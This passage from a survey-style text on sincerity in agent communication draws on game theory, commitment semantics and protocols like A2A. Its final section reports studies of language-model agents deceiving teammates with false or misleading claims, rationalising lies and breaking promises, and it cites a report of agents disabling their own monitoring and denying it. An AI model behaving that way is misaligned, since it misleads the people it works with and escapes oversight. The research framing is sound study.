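The theorem doesn't apply when sending a message carries a penalty. If 95 of every 100 parcels arrive, a team that reports only failures sends five messages instead of a hundred, and the shop learns just as much if the channel is perfect. The helicopter escort also did better by sometimes staying silent. The theorem also doesn't apply if the courier and the shop have different rewards, because there is then no single V for them to maximize.

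### A false report that pays

Suppose the shop pays the courier when it accepts that the parcel has arrived. At five o'clock the courier says "done" or "not done". The shop then either accepts delivery and closes the order or checks with the customer first. The payoffs in the table are invented.

| | Shop accepts | Shop checks |
|---|---|---|
| Parcel delivered | courier 6, shop 10 | courier 5, shop 8 |
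| Parcel not delivered | courier 6, shop −10 | courier 0, shop −2 |

The courier wants the shop to accept in both rows. If the shop were more likely to accept after "done" than after "not done", the courier would say "done" every time, and the report would carry no information. A shop that knows these payoffs should therefore ignore the report and go by the courier's record. If the parcel has arrived with probability p, accepting is worth 10p − 10(1 − p) to the shop and checking is worth 8p − 2(1 − p). Accepting is better when p is above 0.8.

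A courier with p = 0.95 benefits from this because the shop accepts every time. With p = 0.7, the shop checks every parcel, which gives the shop 5 on average and the courier 3.5. If the courier reported honestly and the shop believed it, the shop would get 6.4 and the courier 4.2. The less reliable courier would therefore gain by being sincere if the shop believed it, but it can't convince the shop just by claiming to be sincere.

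Repeated dealings can give an agent a reason to be sincere. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) lists reputation and repeated interaction among the possible sources of credibility. Suppose a courier loses future orders worth 24 to it if the shop catches it in a false report. If the shop checks a fraction r of all "done" reports, a false one is worth 6(1 − r) − 24r to the courier, and an honest "not done" is worth 0. The courier therefore does better by reporting honestly when r is above 0.2.

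The shop has to commit to these checks in advance. If it were sure that every report was honest, it would stop checking to save the 2 units, and the courier would again gain by lying. Without a commitment, and with p = 0.7, there is an equilibrium in which the shop checks a fifth of the "done" reports and the courier lies about 58 percent of its failures. Neither then has a reason to change how often it checks or lies.

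Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Edmund Durfee proposed in 1993 that agents should do this kind of reasoning themselves. Their agents don't assume that messages are true or that hearers will believe them. A sender predicts how each possible message would affect the receiver's actions and chooses the one with the highest expected payoff for itself. The receiver models the sender in turn, the sender can model the receiver's model of it, and so on. In the parcel example, a courier will lie if it models the shop as credulous, but if it models the shop as knowing the payoffs, it will see that its report changes nothing. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee found that communicating is often worthwhile even when the hearer may not believe the message, but that in some situations the possibility of disbelief makes messages useless.

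McEleney argues that agents whose interests are completely opposed never benefit from speaking, because it can only reveal something useful to the opponent. Poker players therefore try not to reveal what they are thinking, except through the moves they have to make.

Smith and Cohen's agents can keep quiet but can't deceive. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes economic models with a similar restriction, where information is verifiable, so agents can withhold it but can't lie. In the parcel example, suppose the courier can send a photo of the parcel on the customer's doorstep, and can't fake one. A courier that has delivered will send the photo, because it prefers 6 to 5. If no photo comes, the shop can conclude that the parcel hasn't arrived. The courier is sincere here because it can't fake a photo, and its interests only ensure that it sends one when it has delivered.

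### What a biased sender reveals

Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that don't directly affect anyone's payoff, bind nobody and can't be verified. The courier's report is cheap talk, and it conveys no information because the courier wants the same response whatever has happened. When the sender's preferred response depends on the facts, a message can convey some information, and Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much in *Strategic Information Transmission*.

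Suppose the delivery day lasts ten hours. The courier knows when the parcel will arrive, and the shop considers all times equally likely. The shop wants to promise the customer the exact arrival time, but the courier wants to promise an hour later, to be safe. Each one's loss is the square of the difference between the promised time and the time it prefers.

The courier can't credibly state the exact time. If the shop believed it, the courier would add an hour. If the shop expected this and subtracted an hour, the courier would add two. In the most informative equilibrium, the courier says only whether the parcel will arrive in the first three hours of the day or the last seven, and the shop promises the middle of that interval, which is 1.5 or 6.5 hours into the day. A courier due at exactly three hours would like a promise of four, which is 2.5 hours from either promise. A courier due earlier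 prefers the early promise, and one due later prefers the late promise, so the courier never gains by naming the wrong interval.

Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, give the general formula for this version of the model. If the day has length 1 and the sender's bias is b, each interval is 4b longer than the one before, and the largest possible number of intervals is

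−½ + ½√(1 + 2/b), rounded up.

A bias of six minutes in the ten-hour day (b = 0.01) allows seven intervals. With a bias of two and a half hours or more, there is only one interval, so the messages convey no information.

The courier in this equilibrium says nothing false, but its vagueness can still keep a team from the mutual belief it needs. If the joint goal is for the parcel to arrive within five hours, the team can't tell from "in the last seven hours" whether that is still possible.

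Crawford and Sobel also show, under some further assumptions, that before the sender learns the facts, both sides expect to do best in the equilibrium with the most intervals. But there is always an equilibrium in which the sender's messages are unrelated to the facts and the receiver ignores them. This equilibrium exists even when b is 0 and the two want exactly the same thing, so common interests make informative messages possible but don't guarantee them.

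In experiments, senders often reveal more than this theory predicts. Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight language models play the sender, in nearly 40,000 calls. The models stated the true value plus their own bias instead of reporting intervals. At b = 0.12, their messages conveyed an average of about 82 percent of the information in a full report, excluding one model that often broke the required format, compared with 18 percent in the most informative equilibrium. Telling the models to maximize their own payoff made almost no difference. People in earlier laboratory studies also tended to reveal more than the equilibrium predicts.

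These numbers are too high, but a receiver that knows the bias can subtract it and recover the true values, so the exaggeration gained the models nothing. Lack of skill doesn't fully explain the behavior, because reasoning models that were told the number of intervals gave a correct interval in 20 to 99 percent of their messages. A designer who knows only an agent's incentives therefore can't be sure how much the agent will reveal.

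### Sincerity from aligned preferences

Asher and Lascarides (2013), in *Strategic Conversation*, derive sincerity from preferences in a logic of belief and intention. They write A > B for "if A, then normally B". A conversation is Grice-cooperative, or GC, if it meets two conditions. Speech acts normally come with their usual intentions, so that someone who asserts something wants the audience to believe it. And an agent that believes another has some preference normally has that preference too. If P_a φ means that agent a publicly commits itself to φ, then

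(P_a φ ∧ GC) > (BEL a φ)

In such a conversation, an agent that commits itself to φ normally believes φ. Informally, hearers want true beliefs, and a speaker that shares this preference won't try to give them false ones. Asher and Lascarides prove similar results for intentions and preferences. They also prove, conversely, that speakers' preferences normally align if sincerity and the other principles of cooperative conversation hold. They point out that theories of dialogue based on belief and intention usually have to take sincerity as an axiom.

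Their result is weaker than Smith and Cohen's Assumption 1, because "normally" allows exceptions. It also depends on more than shared preferences, since the first condition already connects what agents say with what they intend. But a designer can check whether the agents' preferences align. If the shop learns that the courier's pay depends on today's figures, it has reason to think that their preferences don't align and that it shouldn't rely on the default.

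Asher and Lascarides use the case of a witness called Bronston to study conversations without shared preferences. When a prosecutor asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, Bronston replied that "the company" had had one for about six months. This was true, but it suggested that he had never had one himself, which was false. The courier's remark that its van left at nine is misleading in the same way, because the parcel wasn't on board.

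In their model, the prosecutor decides whether to treat the reply as a commitment to "no". Doing so is worth 2 if Bronston is being straightforward and −2 if he is misdirecting, and not doing so is worth 0. If m is the probability of misdirection, treating the reply as a commitment is worth 2 − 4m on average, which is more than 0 when m is below one half. The prosecutor may begin with a low m, as people usually do in polite conversation. But Bronston didn't say "no" when he could have. A misdirecting witness would almost never answer directly, so the lack of a direct answer raises m, in this example to above one half.

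Asher and Lascarides call an implied answer safe if the hearer would still accept it after considering the plainer answers that the speaker could have given. When the speaker's and hearer's preferences align, implied answers are normally safe. Bronston was convicted of perjury for an implied answer, but the Supreme Court overturned the conviction. His answer wasn't safe, so the prosecutor should have asked a direct follow-up question. Likewise, a shop that has reason to distrust its courier should ask directly whether the parcel was on the van.

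### Hearers that can doubt the speaker

A shop that can't assume sincerity needs a logic in which it can receive the message "delivered" without having to believe it. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026) notes that representing lies in FIPA's language requires relaxing the sincerity precondition of *inform*.

C. Raymond Perrault, Cohen's co-author on planned utterances, had already developed a more flexible approach in *An Application of Default Logic to Speech Act Theory*. He thought earlier accounts had paid too little attention to how the effect of an utterance depends on what the participants believed beforehand. He used default rules, which let an agent draw a conclusion unless it contradicts something the agent already accepts. Appelt and Konolige, in *A Practical Nonmonotonic Theory for Reasoning about Speech Acts*, restate his two main defaults:

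- **Declarative:** if x utters p, then x believes p.
- **Belief transfer:** if x believes that y believes p, then x believes p.

Agents can also apply these rules within their beliefs about each other. When the courier says "delivered", the shop concludes that the courier believes D, and then believes D itself. If the shop knows that the courier is lying, it can't use the declarative rule. If it thinks the courier is honest but has just heard from the customer that nothing came, it can't use belief transfer. If the courier lies undetected, the shop ends up with the same beliefs as after an honest report, but the courier still doesn't believe D. Perrault makes the general point in *Towards a Semantic Theory of Discourse* that a speaker can convey an attitude without having it.

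Appelt and Konolige found that the rules let an agent come to believe anything it didn't already disbelieve, just by saying it. Suppose the courier has lost contact with its driver and has no idea whether the parcel has arrived, but says "delivered" anyway. The courier expects the shop to believe this. By belief transfer, the courier can then conclude that the parcel has arrived, because the shop believes so. The courier remembers having had no opinion a moment ago, but that doesn't contradict having one now. Perrault also assumed that old beliefs always persist, so a hearer that already believes the opposite of what it is told can never change its mind.

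Appelt and Konolige's repair ranks sources of information in a hierarchy whose lower levels override higher ones. Evidence about what the agents believe is at the lowest level, followed by the defaults about speech acts and then by conclusions about nested beliefs. An agent accepts an utterance only if it has no evidence at the lowest level against believing it, and the designer decides what counts as such evidence. This stops the courier from convincing itself, and a designer can let the shop give up an earlier belief. Appelt and Konolige implemented the theory and used it in a system that plans utterances. They thought Cohen and Levesque's account was harder to implement because some of its conditions depend on what an agent doesn't believe, which a program would have to record explicitly.

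A hearer may also trust a speaker on some subjects but not others. In *Belief Revision and Trust* (2014), an agent believes a doctor's report that it is sick, but when a report goes beyond the doctor's expertise, the agent accepts only part of it. The method first weakens the report to what the hearer trusts the speaker to distinguish, then revises the hearer's beliefs in the usual way. If the shop trusts the courier about addresses but not about the boxes' contents, and the courier reports that the parcel arrived undamaged, the shop believes only that the parcel arrived. *Dynamic Logic of Trust-Based Beliefs* (2025) gives a complete set of axioms for combining trust-based beliefs with public announcements.

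Van Ditmarsch (2011), in *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders*, treats a lie as an action that changes what agents believe, and distinguishes three kinds of hearer. Suppose the shop believes the parcel hasn't arrived when the courier falsely reports that it has:

- A hearer that believes everything adds the report to its beliefs, which become inconsistent.
- A hearer that believes only what fits its current beliefs ignores the report, so the shop stays committed to the delivery.
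- A hearer that revises its beliefs accepts the report and gives up the earlier belief, so the shop drops its goal.

Agents in joint intentions theory always have consistent beliefs, so the theory excludes the hearer with inconsistent ones. The other two hearers are possible, and the choice between them determines whether a lie can end the team's work early.

Default rules don't themselves make the shop suspicious. In the payoff example, the shop has no record of this courier lying and knows only what the courier would gain by lying. With p = 0.7, a shop that accepts every report it has no evidence against earns 4 on average, less than the 5 it would earn by always checking. To do better, it has to count the courier's motive as evidence, as Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee's agents would.

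### Teams that share goals by definition

One could defend the sincerity assumption by saying that the theory is about teams, and agents with a motive to deceive each other aren't a team. This defence works well for Pynadath and Tambe, whose definition gives every member the same preferences. It is also reasonable for programs that one company has designed to maximize a single reward, although these could still tell white lies or use mismatched codes.

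Levesque and colleagues instead define a team by a joint persistent goal, which requires the members to share one goal but lets them disagree about everything else. The shop and the courier can be jointly committed to the delivery while wanting different fees and deadlines. The courier that reports a delivery at five o'clock but plans to make it the next day has the shared goal the whole time, and lies about the timing, on which its interests differ from the shop's.

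The duty to report rules out some deception, since a member that believes the goal is achieved or impossible can't also want to hide this permanently. But a member still pursuing the goal has a weak achievement goal just by pursuing it, and this doesn't limit what it tells the others. It can announce success too early or exaggerate how much work it has done.

The defence also can't support the theorem about forming a team. Smith and Cohen need sincerity to show that a request and a confirmation create a joint commitment, but the shop and the courier aren't yet a team when they exchange these messages. The courier might confirm a job it doesn't intend to do, to keep the shop from calling a rival. Pynadath and Tambe's model avoids this problem by starting with a team whose members have common knowledge that they share a reward. Two governments negotiating a treaty lack this common knowledge,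 because each still has to find out whether the other wants the same thing.

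## Whether sincerity can be checked: private states and public commitments

Under FIPA's standard, a courier may *inform* a shop only of what it believes, but the shop can't check whether the courier has followed this rule. The courier's messages may all have the right format, but its beliefs, if it has any, are inside a program that the shop can't see. The computer scientist Munindar Singh, in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, argues that such a rule can't serve as a standard for agents with different owners.

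Singh wants the definition of a message to be formal, to describe what must hold rather than how to achieve it, and to treat messages as more than arbitrary tokens. The definition must also let an observer find out whether an agent is complying, which definitions based on beliefs and intentions do not. Singh also objects on philosophical grounds that communication is public and has effects whatever the speaker thinks. Someone who raises a hand at an auction has made a bid, even if they were only waving to a friend.

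Singh makes the same objection to Smith and Cohen. An agent can satisfy their formulas without containing any logic, so the courier's program does not need a variable corresponding to a persistent weak achievement goal.

### What a compliance test would require

*Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language* (Wooldridge, 1999) addresses the problem of determining whether a program respects a language's defined semantics whenever it uses the language. Checking the format of the messages is trivial. To check their meaning, one can treat the condition on the sender as a specification the program must meet. For example, if an agent may inform others only of what it believes, one has to prove that the program believes the content each time it sends an *inform*.

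Computer scientists know how to prove things about ordinary variables, but Wooldridge points out that nobody knows how to attribute beliefs of FIPA's kind to an arbitrary program. Suppose the courier's program sets a variable to 4 when the driver presses a button, then sends an invoice and removes the address from the route. We could read every line and still not know whether the program believes that the parcel has arrived or only that the driver pressed the button. Naming the variable "beliefs" wouldn't help, because the programmer can choose any name.

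Wooldridge's remedy is to replace belief with the kind of knowledge that Halpern and Moses use, which is defined for any program. An agent can't distinguish two moments if it is at the same position in its program at both, with the same values in its variables. The rule for informing is then

do(inform(i, j, φ)) ⇒ K_i φ

In words, if agent i informs agent j of φ, then i knows φ.

Wooldridge illustrates this with a short program that sets x to 5. The program skips a line that would announce that x is not 5. It then repeatedly adds 1 to x, and announces "x is greater than 6" only when x reaches 7. An agent always knows the values of its own variables, so one can prove from the code that every message it sends is proper.

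A courier would find it hard to meet Wooldridge's standard, which lets an agent report only what it knows. An agent can know only what is true, so a courier whose driver left the parcel at the wrong house breaks the rule by reporting a delivery, even if the report is sincere. Wooldridge's language also has a *commit* message, which an agent may send only if it knows that it will do the action before a given condition becomes true. If a breakdown stops the van from arriving by noon in any possible run of the system, the courier's program can't promise delivery by noon in that run and still conform to the standard.

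Wooldridge, Huget and colleagues (2006), in *Model Checking for Multiagent Systems*, still defined sincerity by what an agent believes, but automated the test for it. In their programming language, MABLE, each agent has an explicit store of beliefs, and a separate file defines what each type of message requires. A model checker, a program that searches every possible run of a system, then tests claims about the agents. In one example, an agent had three beliefs, one of them that a = 10, and chose at random which to send to another agent. The checker confirmed that whenever the agent informed the other that a = 10, it believed this. The claim no longer held when Wooldridge and colleagues deleted the line that gave the agent this belief and let it send messages without checking its beliefs.

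The test works because a belief in MABLE is an entry in the store. But MABLE programs can add and delete entries. A courier's programmer could add "the parcel has arrived" just before sending the report and delete it just afterwards, and the program would still pass. The method also needs the complete code of a closed system with finitely many states, so a company could use it to catch mistakes in its own agents, but a shop can't use it on an independent courier.

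### A commitment that others can record

Singh proposes to define messages by the social commitments they create. In the commitment C(x, y, G, p), a debtor x owes p to a creditor y within a group G, such as a marketplace to which both belong. The commitment begins when x sends the message, whatever x privately thinks. Anyone who sees the messages can record who owes what to whom and compare that record with what happens. Agents can cancel commitments, but only as allowed by further commitments, which Singh calls metacommitments. A marketplace might use one to require a refund for every cancelled delivery.

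Sincerity is still part of this account. Singh takes from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas the idea that every speaker implicitly makes three claims: that the message is true, that the speaker is sincere, and that the speaker is justified in sending it. A listener can challenge any of these claims, and Singh turns each claim into a commitment. In the table, x is the sender and y is the receiver. The formulas omit G.

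| Claim | When x promises p | When x informs y of p |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | p will come true: C(x, y, RFp) | p is true: C(x, y, p) |
| Subjective | x intends p: C(x, y, xIFp) | x believes p: C(x, y, xBp) |
| Practical | x can bring about what it promises | x has reason to know what it states |

RFp means that p holds at some point in the actual course of events. Agent x owes the practical commitments to the group, so y can appeal to whoever runs the marketplace.

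Smith and Cohen assume that every speaker is sincere, whereas Singh's semantics requires speakers to be sincere but allows that they may not be. Singh admits that this requirement is hard to enforce. An observer might catch an agent contradicting itself, but can't reliably work out its beliefs without strong assumptions about its design. Singh concludes that the subjective commitments can't be used in open systems, where anyone's agents may take part. The objection to private states therefore also applies to the subjective part of Singh's semantics, but the other two commitments don't depend on that part.

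Singh's account also differs from joint intentions theory on requests. For Smith and Cohen, the requester is bound from the moment it asks, so the shop has to tell the courier if the customer cancels. Singh's formula for a request instead puts a commitment on the *receiver*, though Singh explains that the receiver normally has to accept first. No acceptance is necessary if the marketplace already obliges couriers to take every job. In either case, making the request doesn't oblige the shop to report a cancellation.

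### "I will deliver by noon"

Suppose that at nine o'clock the courier replies to the shop's request with "I will deliver by noon". Under Smith and Cohen's definitions, this confirms that the courier is committed to the delivery. For Singh, it is a promise that p, where p is "the parcel arrives before noon". The deadline has to be part of p. If the courier promised only that the parcel would arrive eventually, nobody could show that it had broken its promise, because the parcel might still arrive later.

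| What happens | Smith and Cohen | Singh |
|---|---|---|
| The courier means it, but the van breaks down at ten and the courier says so | No breach, since the courier reports that the goal is impossible | Objective commitment broken at noon, unless cancelled |
| The courier means it, but the van breaks down at ten and the courier doesn't try to tell the shop | The courier fails to report, as a committed agent would | The same breach at noon, and none for the silence |
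| The courier never means it, and no parcel arrives | Insincere at nine | Subjective commitment broken at nine, objective commitment at noon |
| The courier never means it, but changes its mind and delivers at eleven | Insincere at nine | Only the subjective commitment broken |

The shop, the customer and the marketplace can all detect a missed delivery if they have a clock and agree on what counts as "delivered", but none of them can detect the breaches in the middle column by watching. If the courier is silent at half past ten, the shop can't tell whether the courier knows about the breakdown. Even at noon, the shop can't tell whether the courier lied or was unlucky, since the parcel is missing either way.

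In joint intentions theory, no joint commitment forms if the courier is insincere, so the courier has none to violate. In Singh's account, the commitment still exists from nine o'clock, so there is a definite commitment for the courier to break at noon. But the record doesn't help the shop predict what the courier will do. At ten o'clock, sincere and insincere couriers have identical entries, and the shop still has to decide whether to book another van.

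Public commitments also give less protection against a courier that misleads by telling the truth. The courier might say that its van left at nine, knowing that the parcel wasn't on board. The statement is true, and the courier believes it and has good reason to know it, so the courier has kept all three commitments. Smith and Cohen's sincerity assumption excludes this case, but Singh's commitments cover only the content of the message.

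### What a record of commitments leaves out

In the convoy, each driver needs to be able to take the other's silence as a sign that nothing has gone wrong. A courier's promise to deliver by noon doesn't give the shop this assurance. If the courier learns at ten that it can't deliver, it hasn't yet broken the promise, and the promise gives it no reason to call. In joint intentions theory, a committed teammate reports the problem because a goal of informing the team replaces its goal of delivering.

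A designer could add a second commitment, that the courier will tell the shop as soon as it learns of a problem. But when the courier learned of the problem is also private. To make the commitment checkable, the designer has to tie it to something public, such as an hourly report of the van's position. The shop can then see at once that a report is missing, but the courier has to send reports even on days when nothing goes wrong.

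The two approaches are compatible if designers use private states to build agents and other agents use public commitments to judge them. Singh accepts that beliefs and intentions may be suitable for specifying an agent's design, and objects only to using them as the sole basis for communication between agents. A courier company can therefore program its dispatcher, following joint intentions theory, to give up an impossible goal and tell its partners, while those partners judge the dispatcher by what it promised.

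By the end of the 2000s this division had wide support among specialists. In *Research Directions in Agent Communication* (Chopra, Artikis and colleagues, 2011), nine researchers set out their positions and replied to one another. They agreed that the semantics of communication in open systems must rest on social rather than mental concepts, and that FIPA's semantics is unsuitable for such systems. They also agreed that commitment is an important concept for formalizing communication, but not that it is enough.

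Frank Dignum objected that a definition based on commitments moves the difficulty elsewhere. Observers can tell which commitments a message creates, but the connection between an agent's commitments and its behavior remains undefined unless an institution regulates what agents do about them. Amit Chopra replied that the definition was never meant to predict behavior. A commitment captures an expectation, and an agent that doesn't meet it is noncompliant, whether or not anyone punishes it. Chopra's reply is sound as a defence of the definition, but a shop choosing a courier also needs to predict what the courier will do. Nicoletta Fornara and Marco Colombetti suggested that institutions could make behavior partly predictable by imposing sanctions or spreading news of an agent's reputation.

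Andrew Jones and Alexander Artikis doubted that an assertion is a commitment at all. They held that a statement ought to be true in much the same sense that meat ought to be ready after 90 minutes in the oven, which places no obligation on anyone. Their reason was that stating things works properly only if statements are reliable signs of the facts. Singh answered that they had overlooked dialectical commitments, which bind a speaker to stand by a claim rather than to bring something about, as practical commitments do. This fits the courier's report reasonably well, since the shop can demand that the courier either back up the word "delivered" or withdraw it.

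Jamal Bentahar thought beliefs, desires and intentions still had an important role, because an agent has to decide what to say and whom to tell. Singh wanted to keep such decisions separate from the definition of the language, and blamed the troubles of KQML and FIPA on mixing the two.

Agents can also disagree about what is on the public record, because each has only its own copy. Chopra and colleagues point out that messages can cross in transit, so a customer may infer that a merchant is committed to deliver while the merchant infers that it isn't. Chopra and Singh had worked out rules for updating commitments that avoid such mismatches. On an unreliable network, commitments have an advantage over a JPG because they can exist without endless levels of mutual belief, but the agents still have to receive the messages that create and cancel them.

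### AgentSpeak: beliefs that a program really has

Singh's objection has less force if everybody's agents run on the same kind of interpreter. Vieira, Moreira and colleagues (2007) took this approach in *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication*, using AgentSpeak, a programming language that Anand Rao introduced in 1996. An AgentSpeak agent has a belief base, which is a list of facts, and a library of plans that events can trigger. The agent believes whatever follows from the list. Vieira and colleagues could therefore define each message by the exact change it makes to the receiver's data. This is called an operational semantics, and programmers can build an interpreter directly from it.

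Suppose the courier sends *tell* with the content "delivered". The shop's interpreter first applies a test called SocAcc, which the shop's designer supplies, to decide whether this sender may tell it such things. If the answer is no, the interpreter discards the message. Otherwise it adds the entry

delivered[courier]

to the belief base. The label in brackets records the source, so the shop's plans can treat the courier's word differently from what the shop has seen for itself. If the courier later sends *untell*, the interpreter removes the courier as a source, and the belief disappears if it had no other.

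The semantics specifies how the shop processes the message, but it doesn't make the courier honest. The rule for sending a *tell* puts the message in the outbox without checking the sender's beliefs. But when an agent accepts an *ask-if*, its interpreter looks up the content in the belief base and automatically replies with *tell* if it is there and *untell* if it isn't. The courier can therefore volunteer a lie, but it can't lie in reply to an *ask-if* unless its belief base already contains the falsehood. The shop would do better to ask than to wait for a report, if it could be sure that the courier runs an AgentSpeak interpreter.

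Vieira and colleagues also use the rules to prove that two agents can reach a shared belief, meaning that both believe p and both believe that the other does. The first agent adds p to its own beliefs if it isn't already there, tells the other agent p, and asks it to do the same in return. The proof assumes that the agents accept each other's messages and eventually process every event.

This shared belief has only two levels, far fewer than the mutual belief in a JPG. It is also easy to produce without evidence because, under the procedure, an agent that lacks the belief adds it. The theorem guarantees only that the two lists match. If the courier starts the procedure with "delivered" and the shop accepts the request, the shop's interpreter records the delivery as the shop's own belief, even if the doorstep is empty.

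Another set of plans in the paper resembles the parcel exchange. An agent that takes on a task tells the requester it has agreed, does the task, and reports that it has finished. If it can't take the task on, it says so at the start. The plans contain no message for a task that fails after the agent has agreed to it, so a programmer who wants agents to follow joint intentions theory's duty to inform has to add one. Vieira and colleagues expect that programmers could build joint commitments from similar plans.

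They acknowledge that their semantics formally applies only to AgentSpeak agents, and accept that Singh's approach may suit a general-purpose language better. An old stock-control program with an added message interface, for example, has no belief base to inspect.

### What the Agent2Agent protocol defines

In practice, programmers had often left out the mental definitions. Chopra and colleagues observe that JADE, a widely used framework for writing agents in Java, offers message types based on FIPA's but doesn't implement their semantics. A JADE agent can therefore send an *inform* even if nothing in its program resembles a belief.

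The Agent2Agent protocol, A2A, is a current standard that lets one AI agent hand work to another on a remote server. Google released it in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation, according to Bhagwat (2026), in *What is the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol?* The Agentic AI Foundation describes four objects that it standardizes:

- An Agent Card identifies an agent, lists its abilities, and gives its address and login requirements.
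- A Task is a unit of work with an identifier, a current state and a history.
- A Message consists of parts, which can be text, raw bytes, a web link or structured data.
- An Artifact is whatever the task produced.

None of these objects represents what an agent believes or intends. The omission is deliberate, since the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists "opaque execution" among its principles, so that agents can work together without revealing their internal thoughts or plans. Singh's objection therefore doesn't apply to A2A, which has no mental conditions for an observer to check.

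But A2A doesn't replace them with social commitments. If the courier's agent writes "I will deliver by noon", the protocol carries the sentence as the text part of a message and attaches no obligation to it. In version 1.0, a task's possible states include submitted, working, completed and rejected, as the Agentic AI Foundation records. "Rejected" works roughly as a refusal, and "completed" as a delivery report. An agent that marks the task as completed without delivering the parcel still sends a correctly formatted update.

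Version 1.0 also lets a client verify a digital signature on an Agent Card, according to *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0*. A valid signature shows who signed the card and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the courier can or will do what the card lists.

A shop and a courier that use A2A already have much of what they need for a record of commitments, because each task keeps its history. They would still have to agree that the status "working" commits the courier to finish by the stated time, and on what the courier owes the shop if it doesn't. A2A lets an agent declare through an extension that it requires additional rules, and a community of shops and couriers could publish such an agreement as an extension.

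## Whether language-model agents meet the assumptions

When an agent marks an A2A task as completed while the parcel is still in the van, the shop can't tell from the update what went wrong. The agent may know that the parcel is in the van. It may have read a faulty tracking record and believe that the parcel has arrived. Or it may have no record and have guessed the most likely answer. The sincerity assumption rules out only lies. It allows honest mistakes, as well as guesses that the agent believes. Studies of language-model agents often count false messages without separating these cases, so we can't treat their rates of false messages as rates of insincerity.

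### Stable beliefs

An agent can be sincere only if it has a belief for its message to match. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, measured how firmly models hold their beliefs. They trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to sort statements into true, false and neither. A statement counts as a belief if the probe sorts it under "true". The stability of a belief P is then

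γ(P) = (number of x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of all x)

Here x ranges over the other statements that the model doesn't disbelieve, and t is the lowest probability of truth that the probe assigns to any of the model's beliefs. For example, a model may believe that Oslo is in Norway but also find it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. Its belief about Oslo is then less stable than its belief that Paris is in France, even if it assigns both beliefs the same probability.

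Across 12 models, the median stability was 0.88 for beliefs about the locations of cities, 0.74 for the definitions of words and 0.71 for the medical uses of drugs. In joint intentions theory every belief would score 1, because a belief holds in all the worlds that the agent considers possible, including those in which x is true. Among beliefs with similar probabilities, the less stable ones changed more when repeatedly challenged in conversation, in 83.3 percent of the combinations of model and subject.

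Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models about moral dilemmas and safety questions, had them debate a model from another family, and asked again. GPT-5 changed its stated belief in 54.7 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9 percent. A model's belief that a file exists is probably harder to shift than its beliefs on such contested questions. But the proofs about private discoveries assume that an agent doesn't change its mind once it thinks a goal is impossible. If a teammate persuades the agent to drop that conclusion, the agent also loses its goal of reporting it.

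Geng and colleagues also had the models choose actions that implied a position. After the debates, these choices changed in about 40 percent of cases for both models, so Claude changed what it did more often than what it said. This makes it unclear whether its actions or its statements show what it believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that if a model that only converses contradicts itself, no separate behavior shows which statement it believes. Observers can infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because they know roughly what it wants, but they know much less about what a language model wants, if anything.

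### Sincerity under mixed motives

Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026), in *Trilemma*, gave agents a reason to mislead their teammates without telling them to mislead anyone. In a simulated company, personal agents had to divide two tasks among four employees. Alice and Carol had each privately refused to work with Bob because he had harassed colleagues, but one of them had to work with him. Their agents had read about this in private messages and were instructed not to reveal it. Another agent kept asking for reasons, but an agent could still stay sincere by declining to give any.

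Taraz and colleagues ran this ten times with each of seven open-weight models. Of the 140 agents acting for Alice or Carol, 135 tried to avoid Bob:

| What the agent did | Agents | Under the sincerity assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Made a false claim after acknowledging in its reasoning that it was false | 20 | Excluded, unless the agent changed its mind before sending |
| Made a false claim without acknowledging this, though it had read the contrary fact | 21 | Unclear |
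| Made only true statements, but presented a substitute reason as the real one | 66 | Excluded, if it wanted the others to believe the substitute |
| Did not deceive, in most cases by declining to explain | 28 | Allowed |

In 18 of the 20 acknowledged cases, the agent then argued itself out of its doubt, and in 12 of them it ended up treating the claim as true. Carol's agent, for instance, first reasoned that calling her "strong" for the task would contradict the evidence, then decided that doing so was "not a lie". The theory handles such cases badly because Smith and Cohen's first theorem concerns what the speaker believes when it begins to speak. An agent that has just persuaded itself therefore counts as sincere, even though the receiver is no better off than after a lie.

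Two closed models made false claims less often: Claude Opus 5 in 4 of 20 cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2 of 20. But in a variant of the experiment, Alice's agent could accept a movable meeting at the only time Bob was free. In 8 of 10 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol used this meeting as a fixed commitment that kept Alice from working with Bob. When Alice did not want to avoid Bob, agents usually tried to move the meeting.

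The share of open-weight agents that deceived no one was 38 percent without any instruction about confidentiality and about 20 percent with a moderate or strong one. Adding "never lie on Alice's behalf" didn't reduce false claims, and the number of agents that made a false claim without acknowledging it rose from 9 to 16 in 100. All of these results come from one scenario built to create a conflict, so they don't measure how often agents deceive in ordinary work. They do show that agents can share a task and still mislead each other about it, as the courier did when it wanted the day's figures to look good.

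OpenAI disclosed a case from outside the laboratory in which an agent falsely denied what it had done, ABC News reports ("OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring", October 2026).

#### Broken promises

Some experiments report higher rates of lying but measure something other than insincerity. In a simulated sustainability game, *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compared the move each agent announced with the move it then made. The two differed in 44 percent of cases when the agents had no permission to lie, and in 65 percent when they had permission. A mismatch may be a failure of persistence rather than sincerity, since the agent may have meant its announcement and changed its mind a turn later.

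In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in six games and found that they departed from a public promise in 56.6 percent of scenarios. The researchers assigned the promises rather than letting the models choose them, and the prompt told each model to maximize its own outcome. The models broke their promises in 38.4 percent of cases where doing so would benefit them and harm the group, and in 72.9 percent of cases where it would benefit them without harming the group. Their written reasoning mostly showed little awareness that they were breaking a promise. In joint intentions theory, an agent with a persistent goal is supposed to keep it when a better option appears, but telling a model that it has announced something evidently doesn't give it such a goal.

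### Errors and guesses

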